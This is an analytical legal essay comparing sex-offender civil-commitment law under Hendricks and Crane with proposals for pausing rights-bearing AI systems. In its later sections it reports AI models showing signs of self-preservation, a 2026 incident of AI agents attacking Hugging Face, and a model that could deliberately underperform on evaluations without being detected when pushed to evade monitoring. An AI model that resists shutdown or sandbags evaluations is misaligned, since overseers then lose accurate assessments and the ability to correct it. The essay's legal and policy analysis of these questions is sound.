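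Charles Johnson had molested a seven-year-old girl and used to wait near parks and playgrounds for a chance to approach others. The state's expert emphasized his lack of empathy, saying it reduced his interest in controlling his impulses. But a man with little interest in controlling himself may still be able to do so. The expert also said that Johnson's two disorders together would make him act impulsively and learn less from bad experiences, which is closer to what *Crane* requires. The Washington Supreme Court treated both kinds of testimony as evidence of serious difficulty controlling his behavior, without distinguishing between them.

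Roger Bishop's conduct in prison was stronger evidence of impaired control. He had a long history of molesting children, and in prison he kept soliciting sex from inmates who resembled his victims. A year before his release date, staff caught him with a young, intellectually disabled man who had childlike features. Bishop admitted that he had chosen the man because he had no access to children. Days before the state petitioned to commit him, he also estimated that he would probably offend within nine months. His urge had persisted even away from children, and he acted on it when being caught could keep him confined. Even so, the evidence is weaker than in Williams's case, because Bishop selected a target and may have hoped that nobody would find out.

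### Two doses, a thrown rock and one remark

Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so it is hard to tell what persuaded them. North Dakota's decisions are more informative because a judge must state the facts behind them. A committed man there can ask for a discharge hearing, where the judge decides whether the state has proved its case by clear and convincing evidence. The statute has three elements and does not mention control. The state's Supreme Court added a fourth, serious difficulty controlling behavior, because *Crane* requires it, and the court also requires a nexus between the disorder and that difficulty. The judge must identify recent conduct, which need not be sexual, or something else that shows a present problem.

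The North Dakota Supreme Court's *Interest of Skorick* (2025) describes three cases from 2019 in which the evidence was insufficient. In one, R.A.S. asked for a lower dose of his medication. The hospital agreed, but took away some of his privileges while it checked whether the new dose was enough. He protested by refusing two doses, then agreed to stay on the higher dose if he could keep his privileges. A psychologist testified that the refusals showed he could not control his behavior, and the trial judge relied on nothing else. The state Supreme Court held that two isolated refusals did not establish serious difficulty controlling his behavior.

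It could have gone further. R.A.S. refused the medicine to get something, and stopped refusing when he got it. This response to incentives is evidence that he could control his conduct.

J.M. had thrown a rock at one fellow resident and been in an altercation with another. The experts disagreed about whether the rock was horseplay, and according to J.M.'s expert, the hospital cleared him of wrongdoing in the altercation. He had also written negative comments about other residents in his journal and withdrawn twelve dollars more from a cash machine than he was allowed. Three justices, a bare majority, found no nexus between these small infractions and the likelihood of a sexual crime. J.M. had not acted out sexually, and had finished his treatment or made substantial progress in it.

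The trial judge in T.A.G.'s case relied on insufficient progress in treatment and on one remark about a "cream pie" that someone had apparently taken as sexual. T.A.G. denied making the remark as reported. The Supreme Court held that this evidence was not enough, and that slow progress in treatment does not by itself show serious difficulty controlling behavior.

These decisions limit what counts as a loss of control. Anyone who lives in an institution for years breaks some of its rules, and nobody would be released if every breach counted.

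### Hoff and Skorick

Robert Hoff had been in the state hospital since 2006. When he applied for discharge in 2024, the trial judge found that he had taken part in treatment but refused to use what he had learned. She cited his inappropriate behavior on the phone and with a visitor, his untruthfulness, and his lack of a plan for avoiding relapse. She wrote that he could not control his impulses even in simple tasks, and that his antisocial personality disorder would make it difficult for him to control his behavior.

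In *Interest of Hoff* (2025), the North Dakota Supreme Court sent the case back because the trial judge had stated conclusions without the facts behind them and had not explained how Hoff's diagnoses made him unable to control himself in a way that would distinguish him from a typical recidivist. The state's expert had given evidence on this point, but Hoff disputed it. Eleven years earlier, the same court had sent back another of Hoff's cases because the judge had made no finding on control.

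Edward Skorick lost his appeal the same year. His sexual offenses went back to 1980, and he had been in prison or the state hospital since 2002. During the year under review, staff wrote him up five times, for failing to follow rules, verbal aggression, bullying and impulsive decisions. Peter Byrne, the psychologist who evaluated him, also noted that he muttered, lied, ignored instructions, gave staff the finger and made rude comments to them. He refused group treatment all year. Byrne testified that Skorick's paraphilia and antisocial personality disorder together gave him serious difficulty controlling his sexual behavior, and that alcohol lowered his inhibitions.

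Skorick had another psychologist, Stacey Benson, examine him independently, but he did not call her to testify. The trial judge inferred that her evidence would not have helped him, and the Supreme Court approved that inference. It distinguished the three earlier cases because Skorick had more infractions, had refused treatment rather than merely making slow progress, and had left the state's expert unopposed.

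The two 2025 decisions are consistent, and the main difference between them is how well the trial judge explained the result. Skorick's judge set out an expert's account of the nexus, and Hoff's judge did not. The independent examiner did not testify in either case. Hoff had taken part in treatment and moved up a level, while Skorick had not taken part. Requiring an explanation is valuable because it makes the trial judge think about the right question, but it does not ensure that the explanation is good.

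### Impaired control or disobedience

Skorick's write-ups do not show much about his control. Someone can curse at hospital staff because he cannot restrain himself, or because he hates being there and sees nothing to gain from politeness. To tell these apart, an evaluator would need to know whether Skorick's behavior changed with the consequences, such as whether he behaved when he wanted a privilege and whether he insulted people who could punish him as often as those who could not. The evaluator would also need to know whether he tried to stop and failed. The opinion does not report evidence on any of this. Bullying and "impulsive decision making" are more suggestive of impaired control than mumbling is, though "impulsive decision making" is a label and not a description of what he did.

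At most, the write-ups show that Skorick controls his temper poorly. *Crane* concerns the behavior that makes a man dangerous, and many bad-tempered people never commit a sexual crime. Byrne's testimony about Skorick's disorders connected his poor self-control to sexual offending, and the number of his past sexual offenses showed that he acted on his fantasies. His recent conduct, which is supposed to show that he still has difficulty controlling himself, added little.

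Byrne offered another reason for taking the write-ups seriously. If Skorick broke rules in a highly controlled hospital, he would probably do worse outside. But Byrne also thought it very likely that the secure setting was "containing" Skorick's sexual behavior, so the absence of sexual incidents did not count in his favor. Each claim is plausible alone. Together, they let an evaluator treat bad conduct as proof of impaired control and attribute good conduct to the security, so a confined man can do nothing to show that he has improved. Evaluators can avoid this problem by looking for situations in the hospital that resemble the ones in which the man would be dangerous outside. Bishop, for example, had access to childlike inmates and pursued them. If he had left them alone for years, that would have been some evidence that he could control himself.

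Refusing treatment is ambiguous for a similar reason. North Dakota's court has said since 2016 that failure to attend "might demonstrate inability to control behavior", as breaking other rules might. But skipping a group session is highly deliberate, and a man may have sensible reasons for it. Treatment depends on talking openly about past crimes and present desires. The State of Washington told its Supreme Court in *Thorell* that defense lawyers often direct clients awaiting a commitment trial not to make such admissions, and that prisoners keep quiet about their offenses in the hope of avoiding commitment.

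The state argued that these motives fade after commitment, when people tend to take part fully. But they may not fade completely while each year's evaluator can read the treatment record. Bernard Thorell under-reported his deviant fantasies to his group, hoping for a good recommendation, and the state used the under-reporting against him. Bishop was frank about how soon he might offend, and the state used that against him too. A man who expects the state to use both under-reporting and frankness against him might reasonably decide to say nothing.

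Refusing treatment is better evidence of danger than of impaired control. An untreated offender may be more likely to offend than a treated one, and a judge can take that into account. Refusal is also evidence of how a man manages his condition, since someone who knows he has trouble around children and wants to avoid harming them would normally accept help. But if he could accept help and declines, he is failing to use a means of control that he has, which makes him more blameworthy and arguably more like the typical recidivist.

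### Inferring control from the crime

New York's highest court was stricter about evidence in 2014, when it decided the cases of Donald DD. and Kenneth T. together. It held that Donald DD.'s only relevant diagnosis, antisocial personality disorder, was not enough because the disorder shows a general tendency toward crime and has no necessary connection with difficulty controlling sexual behavior. North Dakota's judges can give the same diagnosis more weight. Byrne conceded that antisocial personality disorder was not a sexual disorder but said it predisposed Skorick to sexual violence, and the trial judge accepted this together with the paraphilia.

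Kenneth T. also had a diagnosis of paraphilia, so his case depended on whether he had serious difficulty controlling his behavior. The state's expert inferred that he did because he had committed both rapes where the victims could readily identify him, and the second after a long time in prison for the first. The court found this insufficient. It reasoned that one can rarely, if ever, tell from a sexual crime alone whether the offender struggled with an urge or decided to satisfy it and accepted the risk of arrest.

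This does more than an instruction could to stop jurors from treating repeated offending as proof of a lack of control, because it requires the state to bring other evidence. The court did not say exactly what that evidence must be, but it expected that a detailed psychological portrait of the offender could show how much control he had. Some men with seriously impaired control may therefore go free because psychologists cannot examine them closely enough to produce such a portrait. Williams refused a second interview with one of the state's psychologists and any interview with the other.

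Gordon Strauss, another of the men in *Thorell*, would be a hard case under New York's rule. He committed his last rape 39 days after leaving prison, while on parole for an earlier one. That was reckless, but he may have simply decided to take the risk. His testimony is more informative. Asked whether he had ever managed to control the impulse to rape, he said he could not recall being on the verge of attacking someone and not doing it. This could mean that he was unable to stop himself or that he had never tried. He also said that his victims had been in places with nobody else around, which suggests that he noticed when it was safe to attack.

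## What a qualifying condition would have to do for a paused AI

### AI in present law

American law does not recognize any AI system as a person with its own rights and duties. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), the law has not even settled whether AI is a product, a service or something else. A developer can therefore suspend a system whenever it likes. The developer may owe its customers something for the interruption, but it owes the system nothing, so it needs no qualifying condition.

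Some state legislators want to keep it that way. *Denying Personhood to AI*, a May 2026 study by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander, analyzes their bills. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, which summarizes a report on the same movement, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. Four of them (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed one. The early sponsors were often thinking more about rivers and animals than about computers. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes a Washington bill that listed AI alongside atmospheric gases and the weather, which a legislator introduced three months after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights.

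These laws change little for now, because their main effect, as AI Frontiers explains, is to stop judges from recognizing AIs as legal persons. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that California has instead barred anyone who develops, modifies or uses an AI from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A qualifying condition for pausing an AI would matter only if a legislature or court gave some AI rights of its own.

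### Alexander and Simon's proposal

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that an AI could have fundamental rights and still be subject to a mandatory off-switch. They do not think today's systems qualify for such rights, and they accept that it may be better to ban building systems that would. Their argument for the off-switch has four steps.

1. A state creates corporations and can dissolve them, so an AI with only a corporation's kind of personhood would already have an off-switch. The difficulty arises only for an AI that is a natural person, as humans are, with rights that the state recognizes but did not create and cannot revoke.
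2. Such an AI would probably have a right to continued existence, which would protect it from permanent deletion.
3. A pause that preserves its weights and state does not infringe that right. It restricts only the AI's liberty, as quarantine and imprisonment restrict a person's.
4. A government may restrict liberty to protect human lives if it follows a fair procedure and uses the least restrictive means that will work.

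Not everyone who favors legal status for AI has natural personhood in mind. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the best-known advocates, mainly want AI systems to be able to own property and make contracts. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes a growing consensus that the reasons to consider AI personhood are reasons to consider natural personhood, which seems premature given their position. If Salib and Goldstein's view prevailed, a pause would raise a much smaller legal problem.

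In the procedure that Alexander and Simon sketch, a specialized AI with no rights of its own would monitor the rights-bearing AIs and quickly disable any that met certain "indicators of risk". Rights-bearing AIs would also promise to report any dangerous goals or behavior they detected in themselves. A board of humans and AIs would then review the case, with a representative speaking for the paused AI, and either restore it or keep it paused. The decision would be open to appeal and later review. An AI that had already done serious harm would instead face a criminal trial, with a higher burden of proof and punishments that might include deletion.

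### What the board would have to find

An indicator of risk is evidence of dangerousness, but Alexander and Simon do not say what else, if anything, the board must find to keep an AI paused.

They cite *Hendricks* once, in a footnote, as the case that upheld laws allowing further confinement based on future risk. They list those laws with other official uses of prediction, such as recidivism scores and no-fly lists. They leave out the mental abnormality, on which the Court also relied, and do not discuss *Crane*.

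They do hint at a further condition. The AI would report "dangerous goals", and at each review the government might have to show that no new technique could fix its "alignment deficit". But they don't require the board to find either one. The board could therefore keep an AI paused solely because it was dangerous, and *Foucha* forbids a state to confine a person indefinitely on that ground alone.

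A fairer hearing would not fill this gap. Alexander and Simon rely on the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a court weighs the private interest at stake, the government's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision, and the value of extra safeguards. The test helps a court decide how careful a hearing has to be, but not what the hearing has to establish. Louisiana could not have held Terry Foucha indefinitely just for being dangerous, even if it had given him an excellent lawyer and a scrupulous judge.

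### Three jobs for a qualifying condition

In the human cases, the qualifying condition narrows the class of people the state may confine, explains why they are dangerous, and keeps prevention separate from punishment.

Antisocial personality disorder did a poor job of narrowing the class of people who could be committed, because about half of male prisoners might have it. An AI condition could fail in the same way. If evaluators rate ten rights-bearing AIs as equally dangerous, and all ten meet the condition simply because of that rating, the condition adds nothing. But a condition can apply to a million copies of one model and still narrow the class, as long as some equally dangerous models lack it.

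The second job, which corresponds to the nexus in *Crane*, is to link the AI's flaw to the danger. Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant tends to flatter the operators, and thieves have stolen a password that lets them send commands in its name. The flattery does not cause the danger, so the remedy is a new password, and pausing the AI for flattering people would be a mistake. Knowing the cause also helps a board decide when to end a pause. Under *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, a commitment cannot continue once its basis is gone, and a board can apply that rule to a pause only if it knows what the basis was.

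The condition's last job is to address Justice Kennedy's worry that civil commitment could become a tool of retribution or general deterrence. An agency might want to pause an AI because it had testified against the agency, or to make other AIs obey. The agency would find either harder if it had to prove a condition that explains the danger.

### If no criminal law applies to the AI

The state leaves the typical recidivist to the criminal law, but today no criminal law applies to AIs. If that were still true after some AIs gained rights, the state could not leave a dangerous AI to the criminal law, so it might seem that the state could pause the AI by proving only that it is dangerous.

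To drop the requirement for AIs, the state would need to show that criminal law could not work on them, not just that nobody has written one that covers them. Suppose a state repealed its law against rape and then tried to commit rapists for dangerousness alone, on the ground that the criminal law no longer covered them. No court should accept this, because the legislature created the gap and could close it.

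Whether deterrence could work on an AI is disputed. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, doubts that a fine affects an AI as it affects a person, or that the threat of being switched off deters it as prison deters people, but he says nobody knows. An article in AI Frontiers is more hopeful. It argues that an AI with goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so the risk of losing these could give it a reason to obey the law even if it felt no fear. But the article also says researchers have much more to do before anyone can tell when such incentives would work.

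Punishment would probably deter some AIs, while others would carry on whatever the penalty. An AI that can be deterred, such as one that gives up a fraud once the likely fine exceeds the profit, is the closest equivalent to a typical recidivist. A legislature can write criminal laws for such AIs, and the state should not be able to avoid a trial by calling the pause preventive.

Alexander and Simon need the distinction between treatment and punishment because their scheme includes criminal trials. They propose retraining as treatment for a paused AI and alteration as a possible punishment for a convicted one. Engineers might make the same changes to the weights in both cases. The changes are treatment if the board has found a condition that makes the AI dangerous and the retraining is meant to correct it. Without such a finding, the AI could fairly complain that the state had punished it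 without a trial.

A man with smallpox can be quarantined even if he has perfect self-control, because his infection distinguishes him from healthy people and explains why he is dangerous. *Crane* had to require impaired control because Kansas was confining men whom it could also prosecute and had already punished. If criminal law could not influence an AI, a condition more like an infection might be enough to justify pausing it, but that condition would still have to narrow the class of AIs that could be paused and explain why they are dangerous.

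### Whether a painless pause needs so strong a condition

A paused AI does not suffer. Alexander and Simon compare its situation to dreamless sleep, except that a sleeper still ages. A man in a Kansas institution experiences his confinement and loses those years of his life. If a pause harms the AI so much less, the state should need less justification for it.

One way to test this is to imagine a drug that puts a man into dreamless sleep for a year without aging him. Kansas proposes to give it to a typical recidivist on the day he leaves prison. He would be spared the boredom and violence of confinement but would lose his job and miss his daughter's wedding because of a prediction that he will reoffend. Most people would probably still object, but much less if the drug lasted one night, so part of the harm depends on how long he is absent from his life.

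An AI can also lose opportunities while it is paused, so Alexander and Simon's claim that a suspended system does not surrender future opportunities is too strong. If an AI is paused while negotiating a contract, the other side may sign with someone else. After a ten-year pause, its knowledge would be out of date, and the people it worked with might be gone.

This suggests different requirements for the two stages of the procedure. Danger alone could justify the first, automatic pause if the board had to act within days. *Salerno* gives some support for this, since it allowed pretrial detention for dangerousness under strict limits. A mistaken pause at this stage would do the AI little harm, while waiting could lead to human deaths. The board's decision to keep the AI paused is closer to civil commitment, so it should require a qualifying condition as well as danger.

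### A pause without end

Alexander and Simon accept that a pause that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. This weakens the argument for a lower standard, because when the board first decides, nobody knows how long the pause will last. If the board requires very little evidence because pauses are usually short, it will in effect delete some AIs on that evidence.

A paused AI is also less able than a committed man to win its release. Hendricks could grow older, take part in treatment or behave well for years, and each annual review could consider the change. A paused AI does nothing, and its weights and state do not change, so the evidence against it stays the same unless somebody else produces something new. Engineers might find a better way to retrain it, evaluators might discover that the original test was wrong, or the public might acquire better defenses against the harm.

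Alexander and Simon anticipate part of this problem. They suggest that at each review the government might have to justify continuing the pause and show that no recent technique could correct the AI without harming its autonomy. It might also have to fund research into a remedy. These protections are sensible, but they depend on someone having identified what is wrong with the AI. If the board found only that the AI was dangerous, the engineers would not know what to correct, and the government could give the same answer every year.

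Someone also has to store the paused AI's weights. Alexander and Simon point out that Anthropic, an AI developer, has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This shows that storage is affordable. But companies fail, and a right to continued existence would have to outlast the developer, so the government might have to take over the storage.

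### The personhood dilemma

Alexander and Simon also think the criteria for counting an AI as a natural person should include moral alignment, along with reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity and perhaps consciousness. By moral alignment they mean a robust inclination to act on appropriate moral principles and an ability to make and keep promises. An "essentially unalignable" system probably would not qualify, so the law would not stop anyone from installing an off-switch in it.

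If an AI secretly intends to disable a power grid and that goal disqualifies it from personhood, its developer can pause or delete it without a hearing, and the procedure described above never begins. The procedure would then mainly protect well-behaved AIs, which seldom need pausing. It would still cover an AI whose goals changed after it gained legal status, or one that the examiners had misjudged.

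Even in those cases the protection would be fragile, because evidence that an AI is misaligned would also be evidence that it is not a person. A government that wanted to pause the AI would have every reason to argue first that it is not a person, since winning that argument would end the case. The AI would then lose its rights on the same question the hearing was meant to decide. This is also hard to reconcile with the claim that no state can revoke natural personhood. Human law does not work this way, and Kansas had to justify confining Hendricks because it never argued that lacking the inclination to leave children alone made him a non-person.

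If the criteria for rights do not include alignment, an AI that intends to disable the power grid could have full rights, including a right to liberty that the government must overcome to keep the AI paused. Opponents of AI rights fear something close to this.

The best solution is to separate having an ability from using it. Personhood could depend on whether an AI can understand moral principles and act on them, and the board could then decide whether it is currently failing to do so in a dangerous way. Alexander and Simon leave room for this, because they assume only that AI persons would meet some or most of the criteria or have the potential to. But a "robust inclination" to act morally is more than an ability, so they would have to weaken that criterion. They would also have to explain what makes a system unalignable, given that engineers can in principle change any of its weights.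 Perhaps they mean that no retraining could make it safe while leaving it the same individual.

### The case against AI rights

Many critics would rather avoid these problems by giving AI no rights at all. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, told *The Guardian* that giving AI systems rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down" (quoted in Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*). He pointed to experiments in which models already showed signs of self-preservation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that rights would make AI systems "much harder" to align and contain, especially if developers had trained them to think they might be entitled to rights.

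Other objections have little to do with shutdown. Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, thinks that nobody can build an artifact that is a human's peer, and that giving responsibility to anything easily manufactured and copied would make it a means for capital to gain power. Brakel worries that companies would let an AI take the blame for risky decisions, and that millions of copies could claim the right to vote or to free speech. He also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of registered voters said AI should always remain a tool under human control.

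Bengio's claim goes too far as a statement about American law. The law lets governments confine people who have every fundamental right, and Alexander and Simon are right that the law could also let them pause an AI. A more practical worry is that rights would make shutdown too slow. Suleyman describes a 2026 incident involving roughly 1,200 AI agents, in which agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If each agent had been entitled to its own hearing, a board hearing one case per working day would have needed almost five years.

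Alexander and Simon can answer that the pause comes before the hearing, so the public would not have to wait. The AIs would wait instead, and the last in line would stay paused for years before anyone considered its case. That would be unfair to it, but it is not the danger Bengio described. Their answer depends on the monitoring AI noticing the threat and being able to act on it. They also argue that legal guarantees could make an AI less inclined to resist being paused.

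The critics have a better argument in *Crane*. Alexander and Simon say that the law imposes "no substantive obstacles" on an off-switch for rights-bearing AIs, but it does impose one for people, because danger alone does not justify committing them. If courts also required impaired control for AIs, the government might have to restart an AI that was extremely dangerous but fully in control of itself. An advocate of AI rights therefore has to identify a condition that such an AI would meet, or explain why AIs should have less protection than people.

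The critics avoid that problem only as long as no AI has a serious claim to rights. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute organized, aims to prevent such a claim from arising. As quoted in *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, it opposes personhood for AI and adds that AI systems "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". Suleyman takes a similar position in Business Today's *‘Stop AI development if…*. He has seen no evidence that any AI is conscious, but if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop development until they could design it out. Stopping would keep people from building more such systems, but they would still have to decide what they could rightly do with the one they had already built.

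## Dangerous capability alone as the condition

Testers can often find out what an AI system can do more easily than what it will do, because they can set it a hard problem and see whether it succeeds. This makes dangerous capability an attractive condition for pausing a rights-bearing AI, since a board could apply it without deciding what the AI wants.

A dangerous capability is something harmful that an AI could do if it tried or if someone directed it to. The AI's propensity is how inclined it is to do that thing. Its dangerousness, the likelihood that it will do serious harm, depends on both, and on who can instruct it and how well its possible targets are protected. A locksmith can get into most houses on his street, but his neighbors have little to fear if he has no wish to rob them.

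### Capability under Crane

Almost any adult could kill someone with a kitchen knife, but very few are likely to. *Crane* does not let the state commit even the typical recidivist, who is both able and likely to commit another serious crime. If being able to do harm were enough to pause an AI, the state could pause it on a weaker showing than the one that is insufficient under *Crane* to commit a person.

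The capability condition would add nothing if a defender made it an addition to dangerousness instead of a substitute for it. An AI that is likely to shut down a power grid must be able to shut one down, so every AI that the board found dangerous in this way would also meet the condition.

### How developers use capability thresholds

AI developers already act on capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity capability, and the ability to improve AI systems. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too.

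Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also used capability thresholds. In May 2025 the company put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

These thresholds work like a building code that requires sprinklers above a certain height, where the inspector measures the building and does not have to predict a fire.

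### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was at that level. OpenAI had not yet confirmed the capability when it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

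OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed it. A model is at the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In one test, Astra attacked a hardened web browser, broke out of the sandbox (the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer), and ran commands on the machine.

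OpenAI released Astra two days later. At first it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend this access to defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue. It trained Astra to refuse more requests from accounts it considered high-risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it also encrypted stored copies of the model and monitored the model's reasoning and actions.

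OpenAI has since changed the limits. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that on November 5 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model for a limited number of customers who test systems by attacking them. On November 17, OpenAI published its safety assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models are at the Critical level, and ordinary paying subscribers can use them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions so much that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work.

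PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* criticizes OpenAI for openly selling what it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. The criticism describes the underlying models fairly but leaves out the restrictions. Those restrictions are imperfect, since the new models were at first easier to trick into breaking their rules than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had to adjust them.

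These were all decisions about a product, and OpenAI needed no finding about Astra's will to make them. Even if the model had been perfectly obedient, OpenAI would have needed protection against misuse, because a criminal could give it orders. The company tested Astra's inclinations separately and judged it more likely than its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to stay within its authorized scope. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more inclined to misuse its capabilities.

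OpenAI responded to a confirmed Critical capability by adding safeguards and limiting access while it sold the model. It has a commercial reason to think those measures are enough, so its judgment is weak evidence that they are. But the case shows that a developer can act on a dangerous capability without shutting the system down.

It also shows how quickly a capability threshold can stop narrowing the class. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work, reached the Critical level only eleven weeks after OpenAI first announced that any model had. If rights-bearing AIs improved at that rate, a fixed threshold would soon cover most of them, making it too broad in the same way as antisocial personality disorder.

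Capability results also leave out much of what determines whether an attack will happen. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The institute tested both models without the public versions' guardrails, and a setup error started them further inside the network than intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's caution that a real attacker would still have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace the network's defenders.

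### The argument from quarantine

The best case for a capability condition comes from the law of infectious disease, which lets a state confine people who have done nothing wrong and have no mental disorder. In *Hendricks*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited this power in answering the complaint that Kansas was confining people it could not treat. It said that a state could hardly be punishing people with "an untreatable, highly contagious disease" by confining them. Alexander and Simon also model their proposed automatic pause on quarantine.

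1. An infected person may put others at serious risk through no fault of her own, even if she has full control of her conduct.
2. The state may isolate her while the risk lasts, if nothing less restrictive would protect people.
3. A highly capable AI also puts others at serious risk, because of a property that it did not choose.
4. The state may therefore pause the AI on the same terms, without showing that anything is wrong with its will.

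The first two steps are sound, but the passage in *Hendricks* does not support the third. The Court was explaining why confinement without treatment need not be punishment, and the same opinion required a condition besides danger. An infection can serve as that condition because it explains the danger.

Capability does not explain danger in that way, because someone has to use it, whether that is the AI, a customer or a thief. An AI that could break into a bank's computers does the bank no harm while it helps people with their taxes. A man with smallpox, by contrast, can infect people just by being near them, even if he wishes them well.

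### Mary Mallon

Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, was a harder case than the man with smallpox because she felt healthy and her infection spread mainly through the food she prepared. An investigator traced typhoid outbreaks in several households to her, and in 1907 the city's health department confined her on an island in the East River. She did not believe she was a carrier, and she lost a lawsuit for her release. The city let her go in 1910 after she promised not to cook for a living. She went back to cooking under another name, and in 1915 officials found her in the kitchen of a maternity hospital where about 25 people had caught typhoid. They returned her to the island, where she stayed until she died in 1938.

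Mallon resembles a capable AI more than the smallpox patient does, because she was a serious risk only when she did a certain kind of work. But she could infect a family just by cooking them dinner, without wanting to hurt anyone or knowing that she had. An AI that can attack a power grid does not attack one by accident while doing ordinary work such as writing a letter.

A closer match would be an AI that unknowingly copied a malicious program into every file it edited. Its good intentions would not protect anyone, so a board could reasonably isolate it until engineers had removed the program. But the condition would then be the infection, which an AI could have or lack regardless of how capable it is.

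The city's treatment of Mallon also counts against using confinement as the first response. In 1910 it tried to keep her out of kitchens, which meant she could no longer work as a cook but left her free. New York later identified hundreds of other healthy carriers and generally let them live at home under rules about handling food. When officials confined Mallon again, they relied on what she had done after a warning as well as her infection.

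A state could treat a rights-bearing AI the same way by forbidding it to search for security flaws without supervision. If the AI broke the rule, the case for a pause would be much stronger, but it would rest on the AI's conduct and what that conduct revealed about its inclinations.

### When the possible harm is enormous

The comparison so far has left out scale. Suppose a man has a 60 percent chance of raping one person within five years, and an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people in the same period. The AI's expected toll is 1,000 deaths, so it may be the greater threat even though it is far less likely to cause any harm. The police can also arrest the man after his crime, but there may be no way to stop the AI in time or repair the harm afterward.

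This is a good reason to act on a lower probability than the law requires for a sexual offender, but it doesn't justify ignoring the probability. If the AI's chance of killing those million people were 1 in 10 billion, the expected number of deaths would be 0.0001. A capability test supports the figure of a million, but the argument also depends on the 1 in 1,000 chance, which requires evidence about the AI's propensity and circumstances.

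The law generally does not confine people just because they are capable of great harm. A skilled virologist might be able to make a germ that would kill millions. Instead of locking her up, the government regulates the laboratories that hold dangerous germs and screens the people who handle them.

A critic could fairly reply that virologists have a long and mostly reassuring record, while a new kind of AI has none. Tests may not make up for the missing record. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. An AI that can do this might also hide a dangerous capability, so a low score is weaker evidence that the capability is absent than a high score is that it is present.

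This uncertainty is another reason to allow a brief pause before the board decides, because examiners need time to investigate. Port officials similarly once held ships offshore until they could tell whether anyone aboard was sick. OpenAI took a milder version of this precaution in August 2026, when it slowed down before it had confirmed Astra's level.

The hardest case is an AI that could kill millions and whose inclinations remain unknown after a long examination. Releasing it puts the public at risk, but holding it makes the AI bear the consequences of the examiners' ignorance. A legislature could reasonably put the public first. But it would in effect be requiring the AI to prove that it was safe, as Louisiana wrongly required of Terry Foucha, so it would have to justify an exception to *Foucha* by the scale of the possible harm.

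### Misuse and theft

Even a well-behaved AI could cause a disaster if a criminal tricked it or stole a copy. OpenAI treats misuse by people and unauthorized action by the model as separate dangers with separate safeguards. If robbers could force a pharmacist to make poison, the police would guard the pharmacy and arrest the robbers rather than confine the pharmacist for knowing chemistry.

Restricting access is likewise the natural first response to misuse of an AI. A rights-bearing AI might choose its own clients, so the state would need something like a license that limited whom it could work for and what it could work on. A license would still restrict the AI's liberty, but much less than a pause would. Alexander and Simon suggest another partial restriction, in which a quarantined AI could keep experiencing a virtual world if it is unlikely to escape.

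These measures have drawbacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Some security researchers complain that access limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can use freely available models with the guardrails removed. Monitoring that reads an AI's reasoning would also be a serious intrusion if the AI had a right to privacy.

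Pausing an AI is a poor remedy for the theft of its weights. The weights remain in storage, where a thief can still steal them and run a copy elsewhere. Pausing the original after a theft does not stop the copy. Taking the AI offline might make a first theft harder, but encryption and guarded storage protect the weights more directly.

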